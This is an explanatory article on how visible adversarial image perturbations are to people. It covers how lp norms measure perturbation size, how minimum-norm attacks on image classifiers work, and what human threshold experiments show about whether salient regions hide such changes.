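# How visible adversarial image perturbations are to people, and whether placing them where people look hides them

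## What adversarial perturbations are and what "imperceptible" can mean

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an image so that an image-recognition program mislabels it. The best-known examples are so faint that the altered picture looks identical to the original. Researchers commonly call such perturbations imperceptible based on a number computed from the pixel values, without asking anyone to look. It is unclear how well that number matches what people see, and whether an attacker gains by putting the change where people look, such as on an animal's face, or whether that is the worst place for it.

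A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so its list has 268,203 entries, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label, such as "panda" or "school bus", from a fixed set. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations. These calculations use adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers set by training the network on labelled images. A perturbation is a second list of the same length as the image's list. The attacker adds the two lists entry by entry and succeeds if the network then returns a wrong label.

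*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" was enough to make a network misclassify an image. The familiar example is a photograph of a panda, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used to demonstrate a quick way of building perturbations. The method finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every value in that direction by the same tiny step. The network then labelled the panda a "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018).

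Such small steps can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose the network's score for a label were a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a perturbation η would then change the score by w·η. If every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With n = 268,203 and the panda's ε of 0.007, the score rises by about 1,877 times m, although no value has changed by more than 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

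The panda is an extreme case, though. The size of its perturbation corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the change. No experiment is needed to show that a change this small is invisible. Experiments are needed for other attacks, which allow each value to move by 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The panda still sets expectations. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the subject with a panda and a second picture that looks the same to the human eye.

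### Why the change has to be small

Researchers give two reasons for limiting the size of the change, and the two call for different limits.

One reason to limit a perturbation is that somebody might notice it. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) make this assumption explicit by describing an "inspector", a person who screens images before they reach the classifier and removes the suspicious ones. The attacker can then make any change the inspector doesn't notice. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with a pixel norm, a size computed from the changes in the pixel values. About a fifth of those 27 assumed that the norm matches human perception without offering evidence, and half used it because other papers had.

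Such an inspector may not exist often. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or system whose attacker would need a completely undetectable change, and could not find a compelling one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that a system verifying millions of faces has no person checking the input, since hiring one would defeat the purpose of automating it. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety has some value, because an attacker can deny a subtle attack more easily and use it for longer before anyone detects it.

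The other reason to keep perturbations small is to preserve the image's true label. To count a classifier's errors on altered images, researchers need the correct labels, and paying people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. So they reuse the clean image's label and keep the change small enough for it to remain correct. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls it a common misconception that the point is to keep perturbations imperceptible. He argues that the limit should be as large as possible without changing the true class. Under Borji's definition, which does not involve visibility, x′ is an adversarial version of x when g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x), where g gives the true label and f is the classifier.

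A change that only has to leave people seeing the same class can usually be much larger than one that has to escape an inspector's notice, but a conventional size limit can fail to ensure even that. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) covers attacks limited to 8 steps out of 255, a size at which standard benchmarks assume that people still see the original class. The researchers looked through the successful attacks and found that the changes "not infrequently" also altered what a person would see in the picture. They relied on their own inspection of examples and gave no count of how often this happened, so the finding casts doubt on the convention but doesn't provide a better limit.

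### Four claims behind one word

"Imperceptible" can stand for at least four claims about people, and evidence for one of them may leave the rest open.

The most demanding meaning of "imperceptible" is that people cannot see the change even with the original beside it. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change indistinguishable. *IAP* (2025) tests this for a new attack that hides a patch, meaning a change confined to one small area of the picture. Each of 28 participants saw 20 pairs of images and could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for the new attack and in 94.5% for a rival called MPGD. All of them had a background in machine learning, which makes them harder to fool than most people. The 4.2% does not mean that they did worse than guessing, because they could call both images clean instead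 of guessing.

A weaker claim is that people cannot see the change when they have only the altered image. The viewer then has to distinguish the perturbation from any grain, blur or compression noise already in the photograph. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants labelled 50 single images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images when each value could move by up to 16 steps, and 27.4% at 8 steps. Interpreting these percentages also requires the share of clean images that people flagged, since a viewer who calls every image perturbed catches every attack. Participants also wrongly flagged more clean images at 8 steps than at 16, which looks more like guessing than like a fainter signal alone.

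Keeping the original out of such a test is harder than it sounds. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also asks about one image at a time, but each set of 50 consists of ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four altered by different amounts. Participants therefore see every original at some point, unlabelled, and can compare from memory. In *SCOOTER* (2025), the researchers assign images independently and at random, so a participant may never see both versions of a picture. Its participants rate how strongly an image has been modified, which is a different question from whether they can see any modification.

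Another claim is that people see the change but think nothing of it. Stickers on a stop sign, for example, are plainly visible, but drivers ignore them. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) observe that invisible changes are certainly unsuspicious, but visible ones can be too. In some of these cases there is no original image to compare with, so a pixel norm can't measure the change. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people banned from a building where cameras match faces and guards watch the doors. They can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.

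The last claim is only that people still recognise the object. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will tolerate this as long as they can follow the fight. Elsayed and colleagues likewise chose changes of up to 32 steps, which people could notice but which still let anyone with time to look recognise a cat.

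Someone who cannot see a change when comparing the altered image with the original will also not see it in the altered image alone, will not find it suspicious, and will recognise the object as before. None of these three results implies that the change is invisible beside the original. An image can also be unsuspicious without being recognisable, or recognisable despite being suspicious. A stop sign covered by a picture of a different road sign may not arouse suspicion, but people can no longer recognise it as a stop sign. The refilmed boxing match is easy to recognise even though it has obviously been tampered with.

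### Just noticeable difference

Psychologists who study vision measure the just noticeable difference, or visibility threshold, which is the smallest change that an observer reports seeing under stated viewing conditions. The threshold can depend on more than eyesight, because two people with equally good eyes may differ in how sure they want to be before they report a change.

Sen and colleagues measured when a perturbation becomes noticeable by letting participants adjust its strength. Each participant started with an unaltered photograph and pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation step by step, stopping when the picture looked just noticeably different. Another key reversed the steps, so participants could return to the original if they were unsure. They knew a change was coming, could take their time, and could compare the images as often as they liked. Sen and colleagues acknowledge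 that an inspector who has never seen the original has none of these advantages. The participants' thresholds are therefore probably lower than those of a casual viewer. Participants also used their own computers and tablets, so screen size and viewing distance varied.

At the other extreme, Elsayed and colleagues showed participants each image for only about 63 milliseconds, followed immediately by a series of high-contrast random patterns that cut short any further processing. Participants sat 61 cm from a laboratory screen and fixed their eyes on a central cross before the image appeared. They had to say which of two objects they had seen, such as a cat or a dog, and were not asked to look for alterations. Time and distance matter because the eye resolves fine detail only in roughly the central five degrees of the visual field, and the image, about 15 cm wide, covered about 14 degrees.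 A fine pattern near the edge of the image may be physically undetectable in so short a glimpse, but a viewer with a few seconds can look directly at it.

The task given to viewers also matters. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) had people pick the images closest to a reference from a batch of altered ones, reasoning that people are better at stating preferences than at putting numbers on similarity. This method ranks the images but does not show whether people can tell the closest one from the reference. Gilmer and colleagues add that motivation matters too, because people with no reason to look for differences will miss some they could have found.

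Even when conditions are held constant, visibility changes gradually with the size of the perturbation. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that volunteers trying to identify the perturbed face photograph performed at chance when each pixel value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255. At 8 steps, they were right 60.8% of the time, a result that researchers could describe as either nearly invisible or detectable.

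### Four things called salient

Borji objects that pixel norms treat every pixel alike, although pixels on edges or in salient regions matter more to people than others. The idea of choosing where to put a perturbation starts from this objection. But "salient" also has several meanings, and a result about one kind of region may not hold for another.

Fixations are the places in an image where the eye rests. An eye tracker can record them, or a model can predict them. Tong and colleagues use a model called DeepGaze II, which gives each pixel a predicted share of viewers' fixations, with all the shares adding up to one. Such maps consist of scattered blobs, whereas salient-object detection produces a smooth, connected region that covers an entire object, including parts that hardly anyone looks at. Diagnostic features are the parts of an object that people rely on to recognise it, such as an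 animal's face. Researchers can find them by covering parts of a picture and checking whether people can still name what it shows.

A model saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a classifier's output, not where people look. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) judges such maps partly by how well they guide attacks on other networks, a test that involves no human viewers. The terminology can be confusing. *IAP*, for example, uses a method called Grad-CAM to draw this kind of map and calls its bright area "attention".

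A reported advantage for "salient regions" is hard to interpret without knowing how the regions were found, because different methods can select different parts of an image. In an invented photograph, for example, a husky stands in snow beside a bright, lettered signpost. Viewers might look at the dog's eyes and the lettering. A salient-object detector would probably outline the whole dog. People would recognise the breed largely from the face and ears, but a network that had mostly seen huskies in winter scenes might depend heavily on the snow. A perturbation on the dog's flank would then be inside the salient object but away from where people look, the features they use to recognise the breed, and the pixels that most influence the network's output. A perturbation on the snow would match only the network's saliency map.

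### Equal size and equal success

There are two fair ways to test whether a region hides perturbations well. One is to compare regions at equal size, by putting perturbations of the same norm in each and testing how noticeable they are to people. The other is to compare regions at equal success, by changing each just enough to fool the classifier and testing which change people notice less.

Sen and colleagues changed the red value of 288 pixels in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes, and let participants raise the strength of the change. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37. At 50 steps the two perturbations have exactly the same norm, yet most participants would have noticed the one around the eyes and most would have missed the scattered one. The researchers chose the eyes by hand and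 assumed that people attend to them, without recording gaze. The pixels around the eyes were also closer together than the scattered ones, so location may not explain the whole difference.

Those thresholds do not show which placement better hides a successful attack, because the changes were not built to fool a classifier. We would also need to know how strong an attack must be in each place to succeed. Suppose it needed 70 steps on scattered pixels and only 30 at the eyes. The attack on the eyes would stay below its threshold of 37 while the scattered attack exceeded its threshold of 62, so the eyes would be the better hiding place even though people are more sensitive to changes there. If the attack needed 50 steps in both places, scattered pixels would be better. Relative to these thresholds, the eyes are the better hiding place only if fooling the classifier there takes less than 37/62,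 or about 60%, of the strength it takes on scattered pixels.

An attacker cannot avoid this by lowering the strength at will. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that, with the method behind the panda, a larger step makes misclassification more likely and the change easier for a person to detect. Targeting the pixels that a network weighs most heavily should reduce the strength an attack needs. Whether people are also less likely to notice the result depends on how visible changes are in that part of the picture, which a model saliency map does not measure.

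## How the l2 norm measures the size of a perturbation

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated with many more coordinates than usual. If each pixel value is one coordinate, an image is a point, and a perturbation η moves that point somewhere else. The l2 norm is the length of the move: ‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₙ²), where n is the number of values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the lp family, ‖η‖ₚ = (|η₁|ᵖ + … + |ηₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Research on adversarial perturbations mostly uses four norms:

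- l0 is the number of values that change at all, by convention rather than by the formula.
- l1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- l2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- l-infinity is the largest single change.

The perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0) has an l0 norm of 2, an l1 norm of 7, an l2 norm of 5 and an l∞ norm of 4. Papers that report l0 need to state how they count changes to a colour pixel. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while an earlier attack they compare with counts each value separately, so one altered pixel can count as three.

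Dividing the l2 norm by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, gives the root-mean-square error, a typical change per value. Engineers who work on image compression more often quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 20 × log₁₀(M / root-mean-square error) decibels, where M is the largest value a pixel can take. Halving the l2 norm raises this ratio by about 6 decibels. For images of one size, all three measures rank perturbations in the same order, so a paper that reports all three provides no more evidence than a paper that reports one.

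### Pixel scales and image sizes

Some researchers store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and others as fractions from 0 to 1. The l1, l2 and l-infinity norms are 255 times larger on the first scale, but the l0 norm and the signal-to-noise ratio are the same on both. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is an l2 change of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale, which Carlini and Wagner use, and 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, which Sen and colleagues use. Below, norms are on the 0 to 1 scale, and changes to single values are in levels, where one level is 1/255 of the full range.

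An l2 norm can be hard to interpret if the scale of the pixel values isn't stated. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured the smallest successful perturbation for 283 networks and report an average l2 size of 14.69 for one of them. On a 224 by 224 image, that is a typical change of 0.04 levels per value if the scale runs to 255, and 9.7 levels if it runs to 1. They also state that their search went no higher than 10, so the limit and the average can't be in the same units. A third scale is possible because they preprocessed the images for each network before attacking, which often rescales the pixel values again.

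The change per value also depends on image size, because a larger image spreads the same l2 norm over more values. Standard benchmarks allow for this by setting higher limits for larger images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list reference l2 limits of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and 3.0 for ImageNet, a set of ordinary ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, so a limit of 0.5 allows a typical change of 2.3 levels per value. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values, so a limit of 3.0 allows about 2.0 levels. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 norm of 3.0 would mean almost 14 levels per value.

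Converting between norms also depends on the number of values, n. If no value changes by more than a, the l2 norm is at most a × √n, and it equals a × √n only when every value changes by a. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses this rule to choose an l2 limit that matches an l-infinity limit of 3 levels on 224 by 224 images. The product is about 4.6, which the paper rounds to 5.

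### How attackers find a small perturbation

*AttackBench* (2024) divides attacks into two kinds. A fixed-budget attack maximizes the network's error within a set limit on the norm. A minimum-norm attack searches for the perturbation with the smallest norm that makes the network give a wrong label. Comparing regions at equal success requires a minimum-norm attack, because it gives a perturbation size for each image.

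The obstacle is that a label changes all at once. Attackers rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixel values in whichever direction most reduces some quantity, and a label gives no hint of which direction brings a wrong answer closer. Carlini and Wagner replace the label with a gap G. A network computes a raw score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. G is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the label the attacker wants, and it counts as zero once the wanted label wins. The attack then minimises ‖η‖₂² + c × G(x + η), where x is the original image and c is a positive number that sets how much the gap matters compared with the size. It runs as follows:

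1. The attacker chooses a wrong label and a value of c.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the image for up to 10,000 rounds to reduce the sum. Each pixel value is written as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and the search adjusts w, so it can't produce an impossible pixel.
3. If the network now returns the wanted label, the attacker records the norm and tries a smaller c. If not, the attacker tries a larger one. Carlini and Wagner repeat this 20 times, narrowing the range of c each time.
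4. The attacker rounds every value to a whole level. If rounding spoils the attack, a further search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

The attack has to search for a suitable c because a small value leaves the image almost unchanged and still correctly labelled, while a large value makes the optimization move too quickly towards the wrong label and overshoot. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger than necessary.

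The rounding step matters because these perturbations can be smaller than one level per value. Against Inception v3, a network that takes 299 by 299 images, Carlini and Wagner report an average l2 norm of 0.32 when any wrong label counted as success, which is a typical change of 0.16 levels per value. A stored image can't hold a fraction of a level, so at that norm at most about 2.5% of the values can change, by one level each. The average rose to 0.96 for a wrong label chosen at random and to 2.22 for the label the network considered least likely. Any l2 norm given for fooling a network therefore needs to be accompanied by which wrong labels counted.

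Linsley and colleagues used another method, projected gradient descent, which keeps the perturbation's l2 norm at or below a limit r. Starting from the original image, the attacker changes the pixel values in the direction that most increases the network's error. If the perturbation's norm, ‖η‖₂, exceeds r, the attacker multiplies every entry of the perturbation by r/‖η‖₂, which reduces the norm to r without changing the pattern. The attacker also brings any out-of-range pixel value back into the valid range. After a few of these steps, the attacker checks the network's label for the image.

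This shows whether the attack works at one radius. To find the smallest radius that works, Linsley and colleagues use a binary search. They start with a lower radius at which they expect the attack to fail and an upper one at which they expect it to succeed, then attack at the midpoint. The midpoint replaces the upper radius if the attack succeeds and the lower one if it fails. Each attempt halves the range, so ten attempts reduce a range of 10 to about 0.01. The fast minimum-norm attack, which *HO-FMN* (2024) proposes a way to improve, searches for the radius during the attack itself, shrinking it for as long as the image still fools the network.

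### Why the result is only an upper bound

Any image that fools the network gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, but failing to find a smaller one doesn't prove that none exists. Gradient descent can settle where every small move makes things worse, even though a better solution lies further off. Carlini and Wagner start from several random points to make this less likely. The binary search can also miss smaller perturbations. If an attack with limited computing time fails at one radius by bad luck, the search never tries a smaller radius, because it assumes the attack would fail there too.

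The bound can be quite loose. On Inception v3, an earlier attack called DeepFool needed an average l2 norm of 0.91, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.32. Anyone relying on DeepFool would have judged the network almost three times as hard to fool as it was. To tighten the bound, Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The result is still an upper bound, and adding a better attack to the pool would lower it.

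Linsley and colleagues allowed only three gradient moves per attempt, so the perturbations they found may be much larger than the minimum needed. They compared the sizes with those from the Carlini and Wagner attack on 100 networks and 100 images, and found a rank correlation of 0.71. This supports using their method to compare how hard networks are to fool, but is weak evidence of how small a perturbation could be. The same problem affects comparisons between regions of an image. If an attack searches one region less effectively than another, its perturbations there will be larger and easier to see for reasons unrelated to human vision.

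### The same norm in a smaller area

Suppose a perturbation η changes a share s of an image's n values, each by the same amount a. Its l2 norm is then ‖η‖₂ = a × √(s × n), so a = (‖η‖₂ / √n) × (1 / √s). The first factor is the change per value if the perturbation covers the whole image, and the second is how many times larger the change becomes when the perturbation covers only a share s. At a fixed l2 norm, confining the perturbation to a quarter of the image doubles the change per value, and confining it to a hundredth makes the change ten times as large.

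The table applies this to a 224 by 224 colour image and an l2 norm of 3.

| Pixels changed | Values changed | Change per value, in levels | l1 norm | l-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 2.0 | 1,164 | 0.008 |
| 5% | about 7,526 | 8.8 | 260 | 0.035 |
| 1% | about 1,505 | 19.7 | 116 | 0.077 |
| 3 pixels | 9 | 255 | 9 | 1 |

All four perturbations have the same l2 norm and signal-to-noise ratio (about 42 decibels). One changes every pixel value by two levels, and another turns three black pixels white.

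How much a perturbation grows locally when it is confined to fewer pixels depends on which norm stays fixed. Confining it to 5% of the pixels makes the local change 20 times as large at a fixed l1 norm and about 4.5 times as large at a fixed l2 norm. At a fixed l-infinity norm, the local change stays the same and the l2 norm falls. For example, an attack that moves every value by 8 levels has an l2 norm of 12.2, which falls to 2.7 when the attack is confined to 5% of the pixels. Any 5% of the image would give the same reduction, whether or not people look there. A lower l2 norm is therefore no evidence that a salient region hides perturbations well if the attack had the same l-infinity limit everywhere.

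An attack confined to one region can never need a smaller l2 norm than an unrestricted attack, because the unrestricted attack could use the same perturbation. In the simplified network from the previous section, whose score is a weighted sum w·x, the smallest l2 norm that raises the score by T is T / ‖w‖₂, and the perturbation that achieves it changes each value in proportion to its weight. For a confined attack, only the weights inside the region count. If all weights are of equal size, an attack confined to 5% of the pixels needs an l2 norm about 4.5 times as large. Concentrating the change in that region also makes each value's change about 4.5 times as large for a given l2 norm, so together the two effects mean each value must change 20 times as much. If most of the weight lies within the region, the confined attack needs hardly any more than the unrestricted one, which would already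 have put most of its change there. Real networks are only roughly linear, but the calculation shows why an attack confined to a small region needs a much larger l2 norm unless the network depends heavily on that region.

Attackers also have some freedom in how they distribute a perturbation. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took three attacks that limit the l1 norm and tend to make large changes to a few values, and reran them with the same l1 limit and a cap on the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32 levels or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. The median increase in the effective number of changed values, measured by ‖η‖₁² / ‖η‖₂², which equals k when k values change equally, was almost threefold.

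The attacks had to account for the cap while searching for a perturbation. Cutting a finished perturbation down to the cap instead lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could not make up the loss elsewhere. The success of the capped attacks varied more across networks trained to resist attacks. No people judged the images. Shirian and colleagues found lower scores on two computed measures of visual difference in some ImageNet tests, but they say this doesn't establish that people would fail to see the changes.

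### What shuffling a perturbation leaves unchanged

Rearranging the entries of a perturbation doesn't change its l2 norm, because a sum of squares doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The same is true of the other lp norms, so switching to a different p doesn't make the norm depend on where in the image the changes are.

Moving a change from a patch of sky to an animal's eye doesn't alter its l2 norm. The standard ImageNet limit of 3 works out to about 45 levels per value when spread evenly over the 288 values in Sen and colleagues' cat experiment. That is above the median threshold of 37 levels around the eyes but below the 62 for scattered pixels.

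Perturbations with the same l2 norm can also differ in grouping and in spatial frequency, which is how finely a pattern alternates between light and dark. For example, a perturbation might raise half the pixels by two levels and lower the other half by two. The raised pixels could fill the left side, making it slightly lighter than the right with a single boundary down the middle, or they could form a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, or gather into a few blotches.

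Moving entries between pixels can change the colours even if each entry stays in its own colour channel. Suppose a perturbation lightens one pixel by raising its red, green and blue values by a, and darkens another by lowering all three by a. Swapping only the two green entries shifts the first pixel towards magenta and the second towards green.

The l2 norm also does not depend on the original image, since x does not appear in its formula. The same noise may be easy to see on a clear sky but invisible on gravel, because texture can hide a change. Vision scientists call this effect masking.

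Shuffling also usually ruins the attack. In the weighted-sum example, the entries no longer match their weights in sign, so most of their contributions cancel. With weights of equal size and as many positive entries as negative ones, the effect typically falls from ε × m × n to about ε × m × √n, which for a 299 by 299 image is about 518 times smaller, even though the l2 norm is unchanged. An experiment that compares an attack with random noise of the same norm therefore matches the two in size but not in how well they fool the network.

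A small l2 norm doesn't guarantee that people still see the same object. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, shows a picture of the digit 6 that becomes a 5 when one pixel changes, a difference of less than 1% in l2 norm. This is a single constructed example, and it relies on an image so coarse that one pixel can open or close a loop, whereas a photograph has far more pixels in each part of an object.

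It is easier to produce the opposite case, a change with a large norm that is hard to see. Borji points out that shifting or rotating an image slightly can give a large lp distance although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. For example, if the left half of a 224 by 224 image is black and the right half is white, moving the boundary one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 pixels from white to black. This changes 672 values, three per pixel, by the full range. The l2 norm is √672, or about 26, which is more than eight times the ImageNet limit of 3, yet few people would notice the change unless they could flip between the two versions. A photograph has softer edges but many more of them. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 10 levels, a one-pixel shift has an l2 norm of about 15.

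### Why researchers still use it

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measure matches human judgement perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others. The l2 norm is easy to compute and needs no volunteers, specified viewing conditions or trained model of human vision.

The l2 norm also suits the search methods. Its square has a simple gradient, 2η, which pulls every entry towards zero in proportion to its size. The l0 norm has no useful gradient for the search, because it counts a value as changed however small the change. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack therefore runs their l2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing a pixel that matters little. The l-infinity norm penalises only the largest entry. If one entry is 0.5 and another is just below it, gradient descent shrinks the first while the second grows past it, and the search oscillates without making progress.

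Shirian and colleagues note that a shared norm lets researchers compare attacks and defences across papers. The image size and pixel scale must match, and the comparison can depend on the chosen limit. Scionis and colleagues found that moving the l2 limit away from its reference value shifted 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend reporting how accuracy falls as the limit grows, instead of accuracy at a single limit, but still measure size with lp norms.

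The last reason for using norms is that they allow proofs. An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, whereas a proof can give a lower bound, a radius within which no perturbation changes the label. For a weighted sum, the formula above implies that if the correct label leads by T, no perturbation with an l2 norm below T / ‖w‖₂ can change the label. Similarly, if someone can prove that a neural network's lead changes by at most L per unit of l2 distance, the guaranteed radius is T / L. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that such proofs were much harder to produce than attacks and that every attempt had needed approximations.

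The l2 norm ignores how the changes to an image are arranged, which is useful for a guarantee. A guaranteed radius of 3 covers every perturbation in the table and any rearrangement of its pixel changes, whether they fall on the eyes or in the background. The defender therefore doesn't need to predict where an attacker will change the image or whether anyone will see it. The guarantee doesn't cover shifting the black and white image by one pixel, because that produces an image at a distance of 26 from the original.

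## Threshold experiments: how much change people need before they see it

If the l2 norm matched what people see, every perturbation of a given photograph would become visible at the same l2 norm, regardless of its pattern or location. Sen and colleagues tested this with the key-press experiment described earlier, comparing the norms at which people stopped for different perturbations of the same photograph. The test only checks whether the thresholds are equal, so it doesn't require knowing the correct threshold in advance. The same data can test any other norm.

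### How the experiment worked

Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all familiar from earlier papers on adversarial attacks, at a size of 299 by 299 pixels. For each photograph they prepared ten perturbation directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes that a participant can strengthen or weaken but not otherwise alter. They designed eight of the patterns by hand:

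- one red value, either in the central pixel or in a random pixel (two patterns)
- the red values of 288 random pixels
- all three colour values of 96 random pixels, which again makes 288 values
- the red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes
- all the values in a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, also 288
- all the values in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels
- every value in the image

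Within each of these patterns, every affected value changed by the same number of levels, called the amplitude here. Values below 128 went up and the rest went down, so an amplitude of up to 128 never pushed a value out of range. The other two patterns came from attacking the Inception v3 network with the fast gradient sign method, the single-step method behind the famous panda example, and with projected gradient descent. Each key press increased the l2 norm of either pattern by the same amount, about a quarter of a level per value.

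Participants completed 34 trials in about 33 minutes. Thirty trials covered the ten patterns on the three photographs, and the other four were attention checks, in which the picture stayed the same until the twentieth key press and then suddenly became very noisy. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who stopped more than two presses away from that point on any check. This left 42 of the 68 people they had recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

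People who saw nothing even at an amplitude of 128 could give up, and they did so in just over half of the trials with a single red value. The threshold in those trials was above 128, but it is not known how far above.

### No norm gives a constant threshold

Norms in this section use the 0 to 255 scale, as in Sen and colleagues' results. Dividing them by 255 makes them comparable with those in the previous section. On the macaw, the median participant noticed the projected gradient descent pattern at an l2 norm of about 1,049 and the change to every value at about 4,402. The l2 norm therefore does not match perception, since the two figures would be the same if it did.

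Spread over the whole image, those norms correspond to typical changes of 2.0 and 8.5 levels per value. The standard ImageNet limit described earlier also allows a typical change of 2.0 levels, so an attack that used the whole limit and looked like this one would be at the median threshold.

The arrangement of the two patterns is a more likely explanation for the difference than their location, because both extend across the picture. The hand-made pattern lightens dark areas and darkens light ones, so it looks much like a slight loss of contrast. An attack raises some pixel values and lowers others nearby, which produces grain. The panda results in the table fit this explanation. The amplitudes are medians from Sen and colleagues, and the norms are calculated from them.

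| Change to the panda photograph | Values changed | Median amplitude when noticed | l2 norm | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value of 288 random pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| All values of 96 random pixels | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Every value | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Fast gradient sign attack | 268,203 | about 4 | about 2,070 | about 258 |

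The last two patterns change every value by the same amount and differ only in which values go up and which go down. Yet people noticed the attack at less than half the amplitude at which they noticed the other pattern.

The l2 thresholds in the table vary more than ninefold, and the l-infinity thresholds, which equal the amplitude here, vary about fourteenfold. The l1 thresholds vary much more, with a median of 8,928 for the 96 random pixels and more than a million for the attack. The l0 norm can't measure visibility either, because it stays the same as a participant strengthens a pattern from invisible to obvious.

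Sen and colleagues test the infinitely many lp norms together by comparing patterns that change the same number of values. If s values all change by an amplitude a, the lp norm is a × s^(1/p), so two patterns with the same s and a have the same norm for every p. If any lp norm matched perception, people would notice both patterns at the same amplitude. On the panda image, however, they noticed a change to 288 red values at an amplitude of 57.5, and a change to 288 values across all three colours at 31. This difference rules out every lp norm as a match for perception.

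People needed a larger amplitude to notice a change to the whole panda photograph (9.5 levels) than to notice a change to its central square (6 levels). This also contradicts the idea that lp norms measure visibility. Changing more values by the same amplitude never lowers an lp norm, so people should have noticed the change to the whole photograph at the same amplitude or a smaller one. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stands out against the panda's black and white fur.

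Some norms still match people's thresholds better than others. Sen and colleagues measured each participant's threshold in each norm, divided it by the photograph's size in the same norm, and calculated how much the results varied across people and patterns. The 3-norm varied least. Changing 1,000 times as many values should lower the threshold amplitude by a factor of about 32 under the l2 norm and 10 under the 3-norm. On the panda, going from 96 random pixels to the whole image changes 931 times as many values, but the median amplitude fell by a factor of only 3.3. Both norms overestimate the drop, but the 3-norm does so by less.

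The ranking of the other norms depends on the calculation. Sen's dissertation, *Learning with the Help of a Teacher* (2020), includes the same experiment and uses the same measure of variation. It ranks the l2 norm second and l-infinity second to last, behind structural similarity and other alternatives. A later version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), instead divides the largest median threshold on each photograph by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1.

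| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| l-infinity norm | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

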